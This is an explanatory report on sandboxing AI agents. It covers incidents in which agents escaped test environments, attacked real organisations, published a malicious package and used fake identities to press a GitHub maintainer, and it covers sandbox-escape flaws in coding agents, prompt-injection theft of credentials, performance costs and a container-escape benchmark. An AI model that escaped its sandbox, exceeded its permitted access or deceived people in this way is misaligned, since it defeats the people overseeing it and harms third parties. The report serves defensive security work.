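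Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, puts more weight on the models, concluding that the best of them, without extra safeguards, "will find an exploit if there is one to be found". The release notes for one version of Artifactory credit OpenAI staff with reporting eight vulnerabilities. GitLab says that the two flaws it examined were previously unknown and that the program's source code is not public, so the agents could not simply have looked the flaws up. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

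California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the hack of Hugging Face. He alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested dangerous models in "a flawed and exploitable testing environment" (Engadget, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). An OpenAI spokesman replied that the lawsuit singles out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (quoted in Khaleej Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026).

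IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* gives more details of the complaint, which no court has yet tested. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, but had publicly reported only 27 of these cases. It also alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent in a training run got out of its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours until people intervened.

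The evidence supports both explanations, but the design of the sandbox deserves more of the blame. A weaker model would probably not have found the flaws in the package service, but OpenAI was testing for this ability, so it had good reason to expect the agents to attack whatever they could reach. The message board required no exploit, and staff had seen forbidden internet access six weeks before the attack. An operator can also change the design, but can't count on every service being free of unknown flaws.

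The risk also depends on the models' behaviour. OpenAI found that some training runs had rewarded agents for probing their surroundings. In early experiments after the incident, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the software and instructions that OpenAI uses in its products. But Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests, and even rare behaviour is likely to occur at that scale.

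OpenAI has since moved high-risk code into virtual-machine sandboxes and placed a second, independent layer of network controls around them.

### Internet access by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they attack a simulated network to find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's prompt told them that they had no internet access, but they did have it, after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment.

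In four of the runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's web domain. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. It identified the system as real but continued. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In the sixth run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after identifying the target as real.

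Anthropic considers the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the models' alignment. None of the models had to defeat any isolation. Anthropic says checking every path to the internet before the tests could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. For example, a small program inside the sandbox can try to reach an outside server, and the test starts only if the attempt fails. The prompt could not replace a network control, and it may have made things worse, because the models mistook real systems for part of the exercise.

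Monitoring of outgoing traffic was also inadequate. The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic did not find them until July. The two organisations it had reached by the time it published had not noticed the intrusions either.

### Internet access by design

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted cybersecurity challenges with the developers' misuse filters switched off. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The agents ran in virtual machines, and none tried to break out.

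In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub. It created fake identities to vouch for the code and pressed a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases only people's vigilance prevented a worse outcome. Some tasks were misconfigured, which led the agent to believe it could not solve them within the rules, but agents also misbehaved when they had correct instructions.

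AISI discovered the activity on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI had no monitoring designed for the test itself, and such monitoring could have caught the behaviour earlier.

Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, was surprised that AISI had run these agents without any network restrictions and thought the attacks were entirely predictable under those conditions. AISI says it already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations, and that staff will now have to justify internet access each time.

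A simple allowlist would have blocked Tor and the file-transfer service that the agent used to contact people, but it would probably have allowed GitHub, because AISI had provided internet access so that agents could download tools, and many security tools are on GitHub. To prevent the fake accounts and the malicious code submission, AISI would also have needed an inspecting proxy that allowed downloads from GitHub and refused everything else.

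## Sandboxing coding agents on a personal computer

On a server, an operator can give a coding agent a copy of a project and a key made for one task. On a developer's own computer, the agent normally runs under the developer's account, with what Docker calls "your filesystem permissions and your credentials". Programs it runs can therefore read the developer's SSH keys (used to log in to other machines), cloud credentials and private files. The developer also wants the agent to edit the real project, use the installed tools and start a web server reachable from the developer's browser. Each of these requires an opening in the sandbox, and most published escapes used such openings rather than a flaw in the host's kernel or hypervisor.

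### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's Claude Code at first relied on its users for protection. It read files freely but asked for approval before every write, command or network connection. *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. But experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, and more often interrupted the agent partway through its work. Interrupting helps when an agent drifts off course over several minutes, but is little use against a command that sends out a key in less than a second.

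Anthropic has tried two ways to make its coding agent ask users for approval less often. In "auto mode", software approves the safer actions, and Anthropic says it stops about 83% of overeager behaviour. The other is a sandbox in which commands run without approval because the operating system limits what they can reach. The sandbox reduced approval requests by 84%.

Approval also fails when an attacker deceives the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt contained ordinary setup steps and an instruction to read the employee's Amazon credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access reliably prevent this, because the instruction came from the user.

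### Seatbelt, bubblewrap and Landlock

Seatbelt is the sandbox that comes with macOS. A program runs under a profile, a set of rules about the files, network connections and system services it may use, and the kernel checks the program's requests against those rules. On Linux, bubblewrap starts a program in new namespaces, with a file tree that contains only the folders the caller chooses. Landlock, a Linux security module, lets an ordinary program give up some of its own access to files and network ports. Under all three, any process the program starts inherits the restrictions.

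These tools suit a personal computer because they work on the developer's real files and need no second operating system. Like containers, they leave the host's kernel exposed to attacks that exploit flaws such as Copy Fail. Turning off unprivileged user namespaces, a common stopgap for kernel flaws, may also disable bubblewrap.

Claude Code uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux to sandbox commands. An npm package's install script inherits the limits on the install command, so it can write only in the project folder. The script's network traffic goes to a proxy that allows only listed hostnames. The proxy does not decrypt the traffic, according to Anthropic's documentation, so it cannot distinguish a download from an upload.

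Sources disagree about what a script run in Claude Code's sandbox can read. *Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code. Now What?* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) lists Claude Code as limiting reads to the current folder, whereas Anthropic describes a sandbox that allows reads and restricts writes. It is safer for developers to assume that the script can read their keys unless a rule blocks it.

Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that the operating system enforces the limits on shell commands and the processes they start. Claude Code's own tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules, so a rule that stops a shell command from reading a file does not stop the built-in Read tool. Anthropic warns that hooks and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. Hooks are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at certain moments, such as the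 start of a session, and local MCP servers are helper programs that give the agent extra tools. To confine all of these together, the user has to run Claude Code itself inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's sandbox runtime, which applies Seatbelt or bubblewrap to a whole process.

*SideKernel* groups the built-in sandbox of OpenAI's Codex with Claude Code's because both rely on the host's operating system rather than a separate kernel.

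### Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel

Docker Sandboxes, a free but closed-source tool that Docker released in January 2026, runs the agent in a microVM on the developer's machine. It shares the current folder with the virtual machine and comes with the major coding agents installed. A proxy on the host enforces an allowlist of domains and adds credentials to requests. The user can see which domains the agent has contacted and change the list while the agent works. In "clone mode", the sandbox has read-only access to the developer's repository, and the developer fetches the agent's changes afterwards with Git.

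SideKernel is a microVM sandbox that Dimitrios Prasakis of Georgia Tech built for macOS. Its virtual machine monitor uses Apple's Virtualization framework and starts a small Linux kernel from Kata Containers. SideKernel shares the current folder with the guest through virtio-fs. If the agent needs another file, it can send a request from inside the guest, which the user approves on the Mac. A proxy on the host adds Claude's login to network requests, so the login stays out of the guest, except briefly if the user first logs in there.

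Prasakis made several choices for convenience that weaken the isolation, and his paper lists some of the risks. The agent can destroy anything in the shared folder. SideKernel makes any network port that opens in the guest available on the Mac, so hostile code can offer a malicious service there. The user can save installed packages and settings for later sandboxes, which would also preserve any malware among them.

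Prasakis compared five sandboxes using 23 tests, each checking for one feature. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, while Microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM each passed 12. SideKernel did best at file sharing, passing eight of nine tests to Docker's six, but Docker passed all five networking tests and SideKernel passed only three. The tests did not measure speed or resistance to attack. Prasakis designed them himself, and nobody has formally reviewed SideKernel's security.

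One survey of 68 people who used coding agents gives a rough idea of how many use a sandbox: 26 (38.2%) currently used one, seven had stopped and 35 had never tried. Of those 35, 60% had never considered it. The 33 current and former users complained most often about having to set up their tools and logins again and about getting network ports to work, with eight complaints each.

Prasakis recruited informally, and a third of the agent users worked in security, so he expects the real share to be lower. But seven of the people who had "never used" a sandbox said their agent's built-in one was sufficient, and counting them would raise the share to about 49%. The survey is too small to give a precise figure, but even in this security-minded group, many people ran agents without choosing a sandbox themselves.

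### Files that the host acts on later

A project folder can contain configuration files that set which tasks an editor runs, which helper programs Git starts and which hooks an agent uses. If a sandboxed agent can write these files and a program outside the sandbox acts on them, the agent can run code on the host without attacking the sandbox. Cymulate's *The Race to Ship AI Tools Left Security Behind* calls this a "configuration-based sandbox escape" and reports it in several command-line agents.

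Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, describe seven findings in Cursor (a code editor with a built-in agent), Codex and two Google products, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. Three of the findings in Cursor were of this kind:

- The agent could change the Python interpreter in a project, and Cursor's Python extension then ran it outside the sandbox while looking for available interpreters.
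- Cursor protected Git's settings by folder name, but Git can keep them in a folder with another name. An agent could use this to make Cursor's Git extension start a program.
- Cursor ran hooks from a settings file that the agent could write (CVE-2026-48124).

Cursor's developers have fixed all three, the last two in version 3.0.0. In Antigravity, the agent could write an editor task that the host later ran. Google accepted the report of this flaw as valid but lowered its priority because it judged the attack hard to carry out.

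Claude Code had a similar gap before version 2.1.2. Its bubblewrap sandbox did not properly protect the project's settings file if the file did not exist at startup, according to Vulners' *CVE-2026-25725 Claude Code Has Sandbox Escape via Persistent Configuration Injection in settings.json*. Code in the sandbox could create the file and add hooks for the next session. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic also received three reports of Claude Code acting on a project's contents before the user had agreed to trust the folder. In one case, opening a downloaded repository was enough to run an attacker's hook. Anthropic changed Claude Code to wait for the user's answer before reading such settings.

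### Command lists, local services and proxies

Many agents keep a list of commands they may run without asking. Codex's list included a Git command that normally only displays information, but certain arguments could make it do more. OpenAI fixed this in version 0.95.0 and paid a bounty for a high-severity bug. In Cursor, an attacker could use prompt injection to change environment variables, which altered what an approved command did (CVE-2026-22708). *The Agent Security Paradox*, by danusminimus, dates the report to August 2025 and the fix to January 2026. Black Hat's *BadVibes* (2026) counts command-injection flaws in more than ten coding agents, including four in Claude Code and three in Cursor. The counts partly reflect how closely researchers examined each product, so they do not rank the products by safety.

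A sandboxed agent can also use background services on the host to do what the sandbox forbids. Cohen and colleagues found that Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI could all reach Docker's control socket and use it to start containers outside their sandboxes. They list this flaw as fixed. They also criticise Antigravity's Seatbelt profile because it allowed everything except a list of dangerous operations, and the list was incomplete. Their firm, Pillar Security, has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells monitoring for developers' machines, but the vendors' fixes support most of them.

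A microVM does not remove these problems if it shares files and services with the host. stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes* lists 12 vulnerabilities from June to November 2026. The most severe, CVE-2026-77179, was in the host program that serves shared folders on macOS. Hostile code in the guest could replace a folder with a link and make that program open files elsewhere on the Mac, possibly allowing the attacker to run code on the Mac itself. Another flaw, also described in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18171* (2026), left a folder writable even though the user had shared it as read-only. A third flaw, a configuration escape, was that Docker's software ran Git on the host with settings that an agent might have changed, until version 0.50.0. Version 0.53.0 fixes the two newest flaws on the list, so users should run at least that version.

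Other flaws in Docker Sandboxes let code leak data through DNS or get an unmasked login token. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, had a related problem. It allowed traffic to Anthropic's own web address because the agent needs that address to contact the model. A malicious file contained an attacker's access key and instructions for Claude to upload the user's files with that key. The proxy allowed the upload, and the files went to the attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic's new proxy accepts only the session's own token. SideKernel's network "kill switch" leaves the same address open, so it needs a similar check.

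### Did Claude escape Cowork's virtual machine?

Cowork's users are often not programmers, so Anthropic put the agent's code in a Linux virtual machine rather than rely on them to judge shell commands. Anthropic said that the virtual machine could access nothing on the host except the folder the user chose and Claude's settings folder.

On 23 July 2026, the firm Accomplish AI disclosed an attack on Anthropic's Claude Cowork that it called SharedRoot. Its researcher Oren Yomtov said that his team connected a folder to a new session, sent one short message "and watched the agent escape the sandbox". He said the agent read and wrote files all over the Mac without a permission request. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that Cowork had shared the Mac's file system with the guest virtual machine through a writable virtio-fs mount,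 which only root in the guest was supposed to use. The agent ran as an ordinary guest user but became root by exploiting pedit COW (CVE-2026-46331), a flaw in the guest's Linux kernel. It could then reach whatever the logged-in Mac user could, including SSH keys and cloud credentials.

The attack needed no flaw in Apple's virtualization software, because the host was already sharing those files with the guest. Only the guest kernel kept the agent away from them, and an attacker with root in the guest controls that kernel. Although the attack did not cross the hypervisor, it was still an escape in the sense that matters to a user, because the agent reached host files that the sandbox was supposed to protect. The limit on folders needed to be enforced outside the guest kernel, but according to Anthropic's description of Cowork, only two of its six main isolation mechanisms are enforced there.

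Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and issued no direct fix, according to The Next Web, but the next version of Cowork ran sessions in the cloud by default. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* says that individual Pro and Max subscribers can now use local sessions only for tasks they started on the device before 6 October 2026. Organisations with existing desktop installations can still run Cowork locally. Cloud sessions avoid this route to the Mac but send any local files the agent opens to Anthropic's servers.

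Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 macOS users had been exposed. SOCRadar found no confirmed attacks and noted that the method needs local mode, a vulnerable guest kernel and the writable mount. Updating the guest kernel removes this way of becoming root, but another kernel flaw could provide a new one. A lasting fix is for the host to share only the folders the user has chosen.

Two other reports about Cowork assume that the attacker already has access to the host. SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) describes an attack on Windows that ran commands as root in the guest and removed its network limits. Anthropic said this was not a vulnerability because the attacker must already be able to run code on the computer. NVD's *CVE-2026-7574 Detail* reports that Cowork on a Mac did not check the guest's disk image for changes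 before starting the guest. An attacker on the host can already read the user's files, but could also hide in the guest, because security software on the host cannot inspect it.

### NVIDIA's controls

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which tests the company's systems by attacking them, requires three controls for coding agents and recommends six more. The table lists each control with a problem it addresses.

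| Control | Status | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Allow network connections only to known destinations | Required | Theft of the Amazon credentials in Anthropic's exercise |
| Block writes outside the project | Required | Changes to files that run when the user opens a terminal |
| Block writes to configuration files everywhere | Required | Hooks in Cursor and Claude Code |
| Block reads outside the project | Recommended | Reading SSH keys and other stored logins |
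| Sandbox the whole editor and everything it starts | Recommended | Cursor's Python and Git extensions |
| Use a virtual machine | Recommended | Host kernel flaws such as Copy Fail |
| Ask again for every exception | Recommended | One approval that covers later, different actions |
| Inject secrets from outside | Recommended | Keys in environment variables |
| Clear out or replace sandboxes regularly | Recommended | Malware or secrets in a saved environment |

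NVIDIA says the agent must not be able to change configuration files, even with the user's approval, and that the user should edit them by hand. For other files, it suggests letting the agent work freely inside the project, allowing a few specific exceptions outside it, and asking the user about everything else. It also says companies should block access to their most sensitive files in a way that individual users cannot override.

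The three required controls would not have stopped every escape described here. Cursor's developers had tried to protect Git's settings, but their protection missed settings stored under another folder name. The altered Python interpreter was a program inside the project, so a rule about configuration files might not have covered it. Sandboxing the whole editor would have helped in both cases, because any program the extensions started would have had the same limits as the agent.

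Anthropic moved Cowork's local MCP servers out of the virtual machine because some had to work with databases and other programs on the host, and updates to the virtual machine kept breaking their dependencies. Anthropic now treats these servers like any other software the user chooses to install. An agent that could change a server's program or settings would have a way out of the virtual machine.

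Build files are hard to protect because editing them is often part of the agent's job. A developer who runs the project's build or tests in an ordinary terminal gives the agent's code full access to their account. To avoid this, the developer can run builds and tests inside the sandbox and review changes to build files before using them outside it. Docker's clone mode makes that review easier, because the agent's changes stay out of the developer's folder until they fetch them.

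## What isolation costs in time and memory

Isolation can slow an agent down or make it more expensive to run, because a sandbox takes time to start, may run programs more slowly, and occupies memory even while the agent waits for the model. gVisor's *Performance Guide* separates overhead that follows from the design (structural costs) from overhead in code that developers have not yet optimised (implementation costs). gVisor's user-space kernel, the Sentry, will always need its own memory and add software between a program and the host. Developers can make its network code faster, so old measurements of that code go out of date.

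Three studies from 2019 and 2020 serve as a historical baseline. *The True Cost of Containing* (Young, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) compared gVisor with ordinary Docker containers on a server with 16 cores and 128 GB of memory. Agache and colleagues tested Firecracker on an Amazon server with 48 cores and 384 GB. *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* (Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift, 2020) tested containers, gVisor and Firecracker on a ten-core machine with 64 GB. The gVisor timings in the table are for its KVM platform.

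| Measurement | Container | gVisor | Firecracker | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create and remove one sandbox | 1.01 s | 1.12 s | – | Young and colleagues, 2019 |
| Boot a configured microVM, 50 at a time (99% finish within) | – | – | 0.146 s | Agache and colleagues, 2020 |
| Make a simple system call | 0.29 µs | 0.63 µs | – | Young and colleagues, 2019 |
| Open and close a file on the host | 2.4 µs | 518 µs | – | Young and colleagues, 2019 |
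| Send data over a 10 Gbit/s network | Slightly slower than the host | 0.8 Gbit/s | As fast as the host | Anjali and colleagues, 2020 |
| Network round trip | 149 µs | 319 µs | 371 µs | Anjali and colleagues, 2020 |
| Fixed memory per sandbox | – | 15 MB (design figure) | 3 MB | Young and colleagues, 2019; Agache and colleagues, 2020 |

### Start-up time

The microVM's start time in the table is one-seventh of the container's, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because they cover different steps. Young and colleagues timed Docker's whole cycle, including the container's removal. Agache and colleagues timed Firecracker from the end of its configuration until the guest kernel launched its first program. Their microVMs also had no network card, and adding one would have lengthened the start time by about 20 milliseconds.

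The guest kernel affected boot time more than the VMM did. Firecracker booted roughly 50 milliseconds faster than QEMU, but replacing the stripped-down guest kernel with the Ubuntu 18.04 kernel added 900 milliseconds. The Ubuntu kernel spent part of that time waiting for old devices that Firecracker does not emulate.

An operator can spare customers the wait for a microVM to boot by keeping extra ones running. Amazon's Lambda does this, and the number of extras it needs is the creation rate multiplied by the creation time. If a microVM takes 125 milliseconds to create and customers request eight per second, one extra is enough on average.

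Agents often wait much longer for software to download and unpack than for the sandbox itself to start. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which a container whose image was not yet on the host took 17.4 seconds to get ready over a 1 Gbit/s link. Downloading and unpacking three large Python packages in the image (pandas, PyTorch and NLTK) took 15 of those seconds. The difference between booting a microVM and starting a container is negligible by comparison.

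Storing the right image on every host would avoid the download, but the packages an agent will need can't always be predicted. Sivaraman and colleagues examined 6,833 recorded agent sessions and found that in 30.8% of them the agent imported new packages after its first turn.

### System calls, files and network traffic

Isolation barely slows pure computation, because the program's instructions run directly on the processor. When Anjali and colleagues ran a search for prime numbers, containers, gVisor and Firecracker all performed about as well as the host. Their performance differs when a program makes system calls.

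gVisor's overhead depends on which component handles a system call. Young and colleagues timed three versions of the same simple call. The version handled entirely within the Sentry took 0.63 microseconds, the one that needed the host kernel took about 6, and the one that went through the Gofer, the helper process that opens host files, took 45. Opening and closing a host file took 518 microseconds, 216 times as long as in a container. At that rate, opening and closing 100,000 files during a build would take 52 seconds, compared with a quarter of a second in a container.

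Python programs started slowly under gVisor because they open many small files at startup. Importing common packages from a host directory usually took two to four times as long as in a container. Imports from a file system that the Sentry keeps in memory were 40% to 70% faster than from the host directory, and some were faster than in the container.

These results predate directfs, the mode in which the Sentry opens host files without the Gofer, so current versions should do better. Later reports from real deployments describe smaller slowdowns. In a post published by gVisor (2021), engineers at the Chinese payments company Ant wrote that 70% of their applications had less than 1% overhead and another 25% had less than 3%. Some applications they had optimised ran faster than under runc. Maiti, whose company runs nine agents under gVisor, reported in 2026 that reading files in sequence was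 about 20% to 40% slower. A program that mostly opens small files could still slow down much more than either report describes.

In 2020, Firecracker's virtual disk handled requests one at a time, so a guest could make only about 13,000 small reads per second from a host disk capable of more than 340,000. A single small read took only 49 microseconds longer than on the host, so the limit mattered mainly to programs that issue many reads at once. Reading files already in the guest's page cache does not use the virtual disk.

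Anjali and colleagues found that Firecracker wrote files faster than the host because it did not wait for the data to reach the physical disk. A crash could therefore lose recent writes, which would be unacceptable for a database but may be fine for a sandbox that the operator will delete in ten minutes.

In 2019, a 1 GB download under gVisor ran at 34% of its speed in a container, though a 1 MB download was about as fast. Anjali and colleagues measured an improvement of nearly 800% in gVisor's network speed in less than a year, which shows how quickly such figures become outdated. In his 2026 deployment, Maiti put the extra time to open a connection at 2 to 5 milliseconds, while the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond.

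Even an ordinary container has some overhead. In Wang and Zheng's 2026 test of Redis, a fast in-memory database, Docker handled about 76% as many requests per second as the bare machine, and the time within which 99% of requests finished was roughly three times as long. Wang and Zheng were testing their own alternative to Docker, and their workload of small requests from 50 clients was demanding. The overhead would hardly slow an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model.

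### Snapshots and clones

A snapshot saves a sandbox that has already started, so later sandboxes can skip the preparation. To take a snapshot of a microVM, the VMM pauses the virtual processors and saves their registers, the state of the emulated devices and the guest's memory to files. To restore it, a new VMM process loads the registers and device state, uses the saved memory file as the guest's memory and resumes the processors. The guest kernel does not boot again, and any program that was running continues from where it stopped.

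The host can resume the guest before reading the whole memory file and load each page when the guest first accesses it, though this slows the guest just after a restore. The operator can also restore the same snapshot many times, which is called cloning. The clones share the original pages, and the host makes a private copy of a page only when a clone changes it. Ten clones of a 1 GiB guest that each change 100 MiB can therefore fit in about 2 GiB instead of 10.

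Researchers first wanted sandboxes to start quickly for cloud functions, small programs that often run for only a few hundred milliseconds. *SnapFaaS*, a research poster on restoring such functions from snapshots, points out that booting a Firecracker virtual machine also takes hundreds of milliseconds, so starting the sandbox can use as many resources as running the function.

For agents, taking the snapshot after the software has loaded saves more time. Sivaraman and colleagues tested this with containers. Importing pandas, PyTorch or NLTK from disk took 2.7 to 7.3 seconds. Compiling the packages' code ahead of time reduced this to between 1 and 2.8 seconds, and restoring a snapshot taken after the import took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds.

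Restore time grows with the size of the snapshot. On the researchers' machine it was about 0.32 seconds plus 0.0031 seconds per megabyte, so a 100 MB snapshot took roughly 0.63 seconds. A single snapshot containing every popular package would be slow to restore, so their system, Readie, keeps a set of smaller ones. It chooses the one with the lowest predicted total time to restore the snapshot and import any missing packages. In tests with about 15,000 scripts, many of them for data analysis, Readie started 3 to 22 times faster than existing methods that used the same storage, and whole runs finished 1.3 to 3.3 times faster.

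Cloning creates a security problem because every clone starts with the same memory, including the state of its random number generators. Two clones could therefore generate the same encryption key soon after they resume. If the clones belong to different customers, one customer may then be able to read the other's traffic.

Some VMMs provide a virtual device that notifies the guest when it has resumed from a snapshot, and recent Linux kernels respond by reseeding their random number generator. This does not help programs that keep their own generators. Python's "random" module, for example, seeds itself when a program imports it. If the operator takes the snapshot after the import, every clone produces the same sequence until something reseeds the module. Container snapshots have this problem too, although the kernel's generator is safe because it belongs to the host's kernel, which the snapshot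 does not copy.

Any secret in memory when the operator takes the snapshot, such as a login token, also ends up in every clone and in the snapshot file. The operator should take the snapshot before any user's data or keys enter the sandbox, then give each clone a new identity, new credentials and fresh randomness before it runs untrusted code. A snapshot also includes the running guest kernel, so after a kernel fix the operator has to make new snapshots as well as new images.

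Sharing pages between tenants also creates a side channel that can reveal which pages another tenant has just used. For this reason, Agache and colleagues recommend turning off the feature that merges identical memory pages and avoiding shared files. An operator who follows that advice can still clone snapshots, but should share pages only among the same customer's clones.

### When a slower sandbox matters

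A simple model shows how these costs affect an agent's task:

task time = start-up time + number of steps × (model response time + execution time × slowdown)

Suppose a coding task has 40 steps. At each step, the model takes 2 seconds to respond and the command it writes takes half a second to run in a container. The sandbox takes 1 second to start, so the task takes 1 + 40 × 2.5 = 101 seconds. If another sandbox makes commands take 30% longer, each step takes 2.65 seconds and the task takes 107 seconds. An extra 5 milliseconds to open a connection at every step would add only 0.2 seconds to the task.

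Suppose the agent builds a large program that reads and writes thousands of small files. The task has three steps, and each runs for 200 seconds in a container.

| Task | Container | Commands 30% slower | Commands three times slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding task: 40 steps, 0.5 s of execution each | 101 s | 107 s | 141 s |
| Build: 3 steps, 200 s of execution each | 607 s | 787 s | 1,807 s |

A 30% slowdown makes the coding task take 6% longer and the build 30% longer. A ten-minute build would take half an hour if it ran three times slower, which is within the range that Young and colleagues measured for Python imports under gVisor. To reduce the slowdown, the operator could move the project's files into memory that the sandbox manages itself, or run builds in a microVM whose guest kernel handles the files.

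Start-up time matters most for short tasks. If an agent runs a single one-second script, a 17-second wait for an image takes up most of the total time. The same wait would add about 16% to the time for the 40-step example.

These assumptions can be checked against *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), in which four models used a Docker sandbox for tasks such as mathematics, chemistry and long-document reading. Running commands took between 1.9% and 3.5% of the total time, so a sandbox that doubled execution time would have lengthened the tasks by at most 3.5%. The tasks did not include large software projects, where an agent that repeatedly runs a slow test suite will be closer to the build example.

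### How many sandboxes fit on a server

The number of sandboxes that fit on a server depends first on memory. Suppose a server has 512 GiB and the operator keeps 32 GiB for the host, leaving 480 GiB for sandboxes. The next table adds the historical overhead figures to the memory that the agent's programs need. Agache and colleagues measured an overhead of about 131 MB for QEMU and 3 MB for Firecracker. The Firecracker figure covers only the VMM, so the table assumes another 64 MiB for each guest kernel. The smaller workload, 200 MiB, is close to the peak that Cheng and colleagues report for each of their containers. The larger, 2 GiB, is a plausible amount for building a web application.

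| Isolation | Overhead per sandbox | Sandboxes with 200 MiB of programs | Sandboxes with 2 GiB of programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Close to zero | 2,457 | 240 |
| gVisor | 15 MiB | 2,286 | 238 |
| Firecracker | 67 MiB | 1,840 | 232 |
| QEMU | 195 MiB | 1,244 | 219 |

For the larger workload, Firecracker reduces capacity by about 3% and QEMU by 9%. The difference is much greater for small sandboxes, but a server may run out of processor time before memory. In the 40-step coding task, a sandbox executes commands for about a fifth of the time. If each command uses one core, 240 such sandboxes would fully occupy a 48-core server. Even if they executed commands only 4% of the time, the server could support 1,200 sandboxes, which is still fewer than fit in memory under QEMU.

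Slow execution can therefore affect the operator more than the user. The 30% slowdown made the coding task take only 6% longer, but if the extra time is spent on processor work rather than waiting, the operator needs 30% more processor capacity to run the same number of tasks.

The table also assumes that every sandbox uses its maximum memory at once, but most use less. Containers take memory from the host as they need it and return it when a program ends. The host can also allocate a microVM's memory only when the guest uses it, but a guest tends to keep freed memory for its file cache unless the VMM reclaims it.

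Operators can exploit the difference by promising sandboxes more memory and processor time than the server has, which is called oversubscription. Agache and colleagues tested ratios above 20 to 1 and used up to 10 to 1 in production. They describe this as a statistical bet that the sandboxes will not all be busy at once. Oversubscription works best when customers run unrelated programs, because copies of the same application tend to need resources at the same time.

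### Sandboxes for training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each task many times, and the training software rewards the attempts that succeed. Each attempt normally gets a fresh sandbox so that files left by one cannot help the next. With 500 tasks and 16 attempts at each, a single round needs 8,000 sandboxes, many of which start together and run similar programs. If the round cannot finish until the slowest attempt does, expensive GPUs may sit idle while they wait.

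Creating sandboxes can become a bottleneck. Young and colleagues could create and remove at most 2.6 Docker containers per second on their 2019 server, however many they started in parallel. At that rate, creating and removing 8,000 containers would take one machine about 51 minutes. To go faster, operators have to spread the work over many hosts, keep spare sandboxes ready or restore snapshots.

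Images also take up a lot of storage. Collections of software engineering tasks usually have a separate image for each task, with the right version of every dependency. Cheng and colleagues cite 6 terabytes for one such collection, SWE-Gym. They used a single 1.1 GB image for all their tasks and let the model install whatever else it needed. This saves storage but increases network traffic, since many sandboxes may download the same package. The agent's code also then needs internet access or a package mirror. OpenAI's agents escaped through a service set up to supply packages.

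These pressures favour isolation that is easy to run in large numbers. Containers start from the images that most training tasks already use, and they work on any rented Linux machine. MicroVMs need either bare metal or nested virtualization. Tencent runs its training sandboxes on gVisor, a compromise that isolates better than a container and needs no virtualization support on its default platform.

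Memory is a weaker reason to choose plain containers. Cheng and colleagues calculate that 512 of their containers need about 100 GB, or 5% of the memory in the GPU server they used. Giving each container a Firecracker microVM, at the 67 MiB assumed above, would add about 34 GB, less than 2% of the server's memory. Commands also took so little of the total time that running them moderately slower would barely have delayed the work.

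Training code also needs caution, even though it runs only briefly, because some of OpenAI's training runs rewarded agents for probing their surroundings. The extra memory for microVMs costs little compared with the GPUs a laboratory already pays for. It is harder to get enough machines that can run microVMs safely and to keep thousands of images and snapshots up to date on them.

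## How well AI models can break out of containers

SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that Marchand and colleagues at the University of Oxford and AISI released in March 2026, measures how well AI models can break out of containers. In each task, a model runs inside a container with a known weakness and is told to escape. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 escaped in about half of their attempts. In a later round, Claude Mythos Preview solved every task at least once.

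### How the benchmark works

Each container runs inside a virtual machine. The model gets a command line in the container, usually as root, and can reach the internet but has no search tool. A file in the virtual machine, outside the container, holds a short text called a flag. An attempt succeeds only if the model submits the exact flag.

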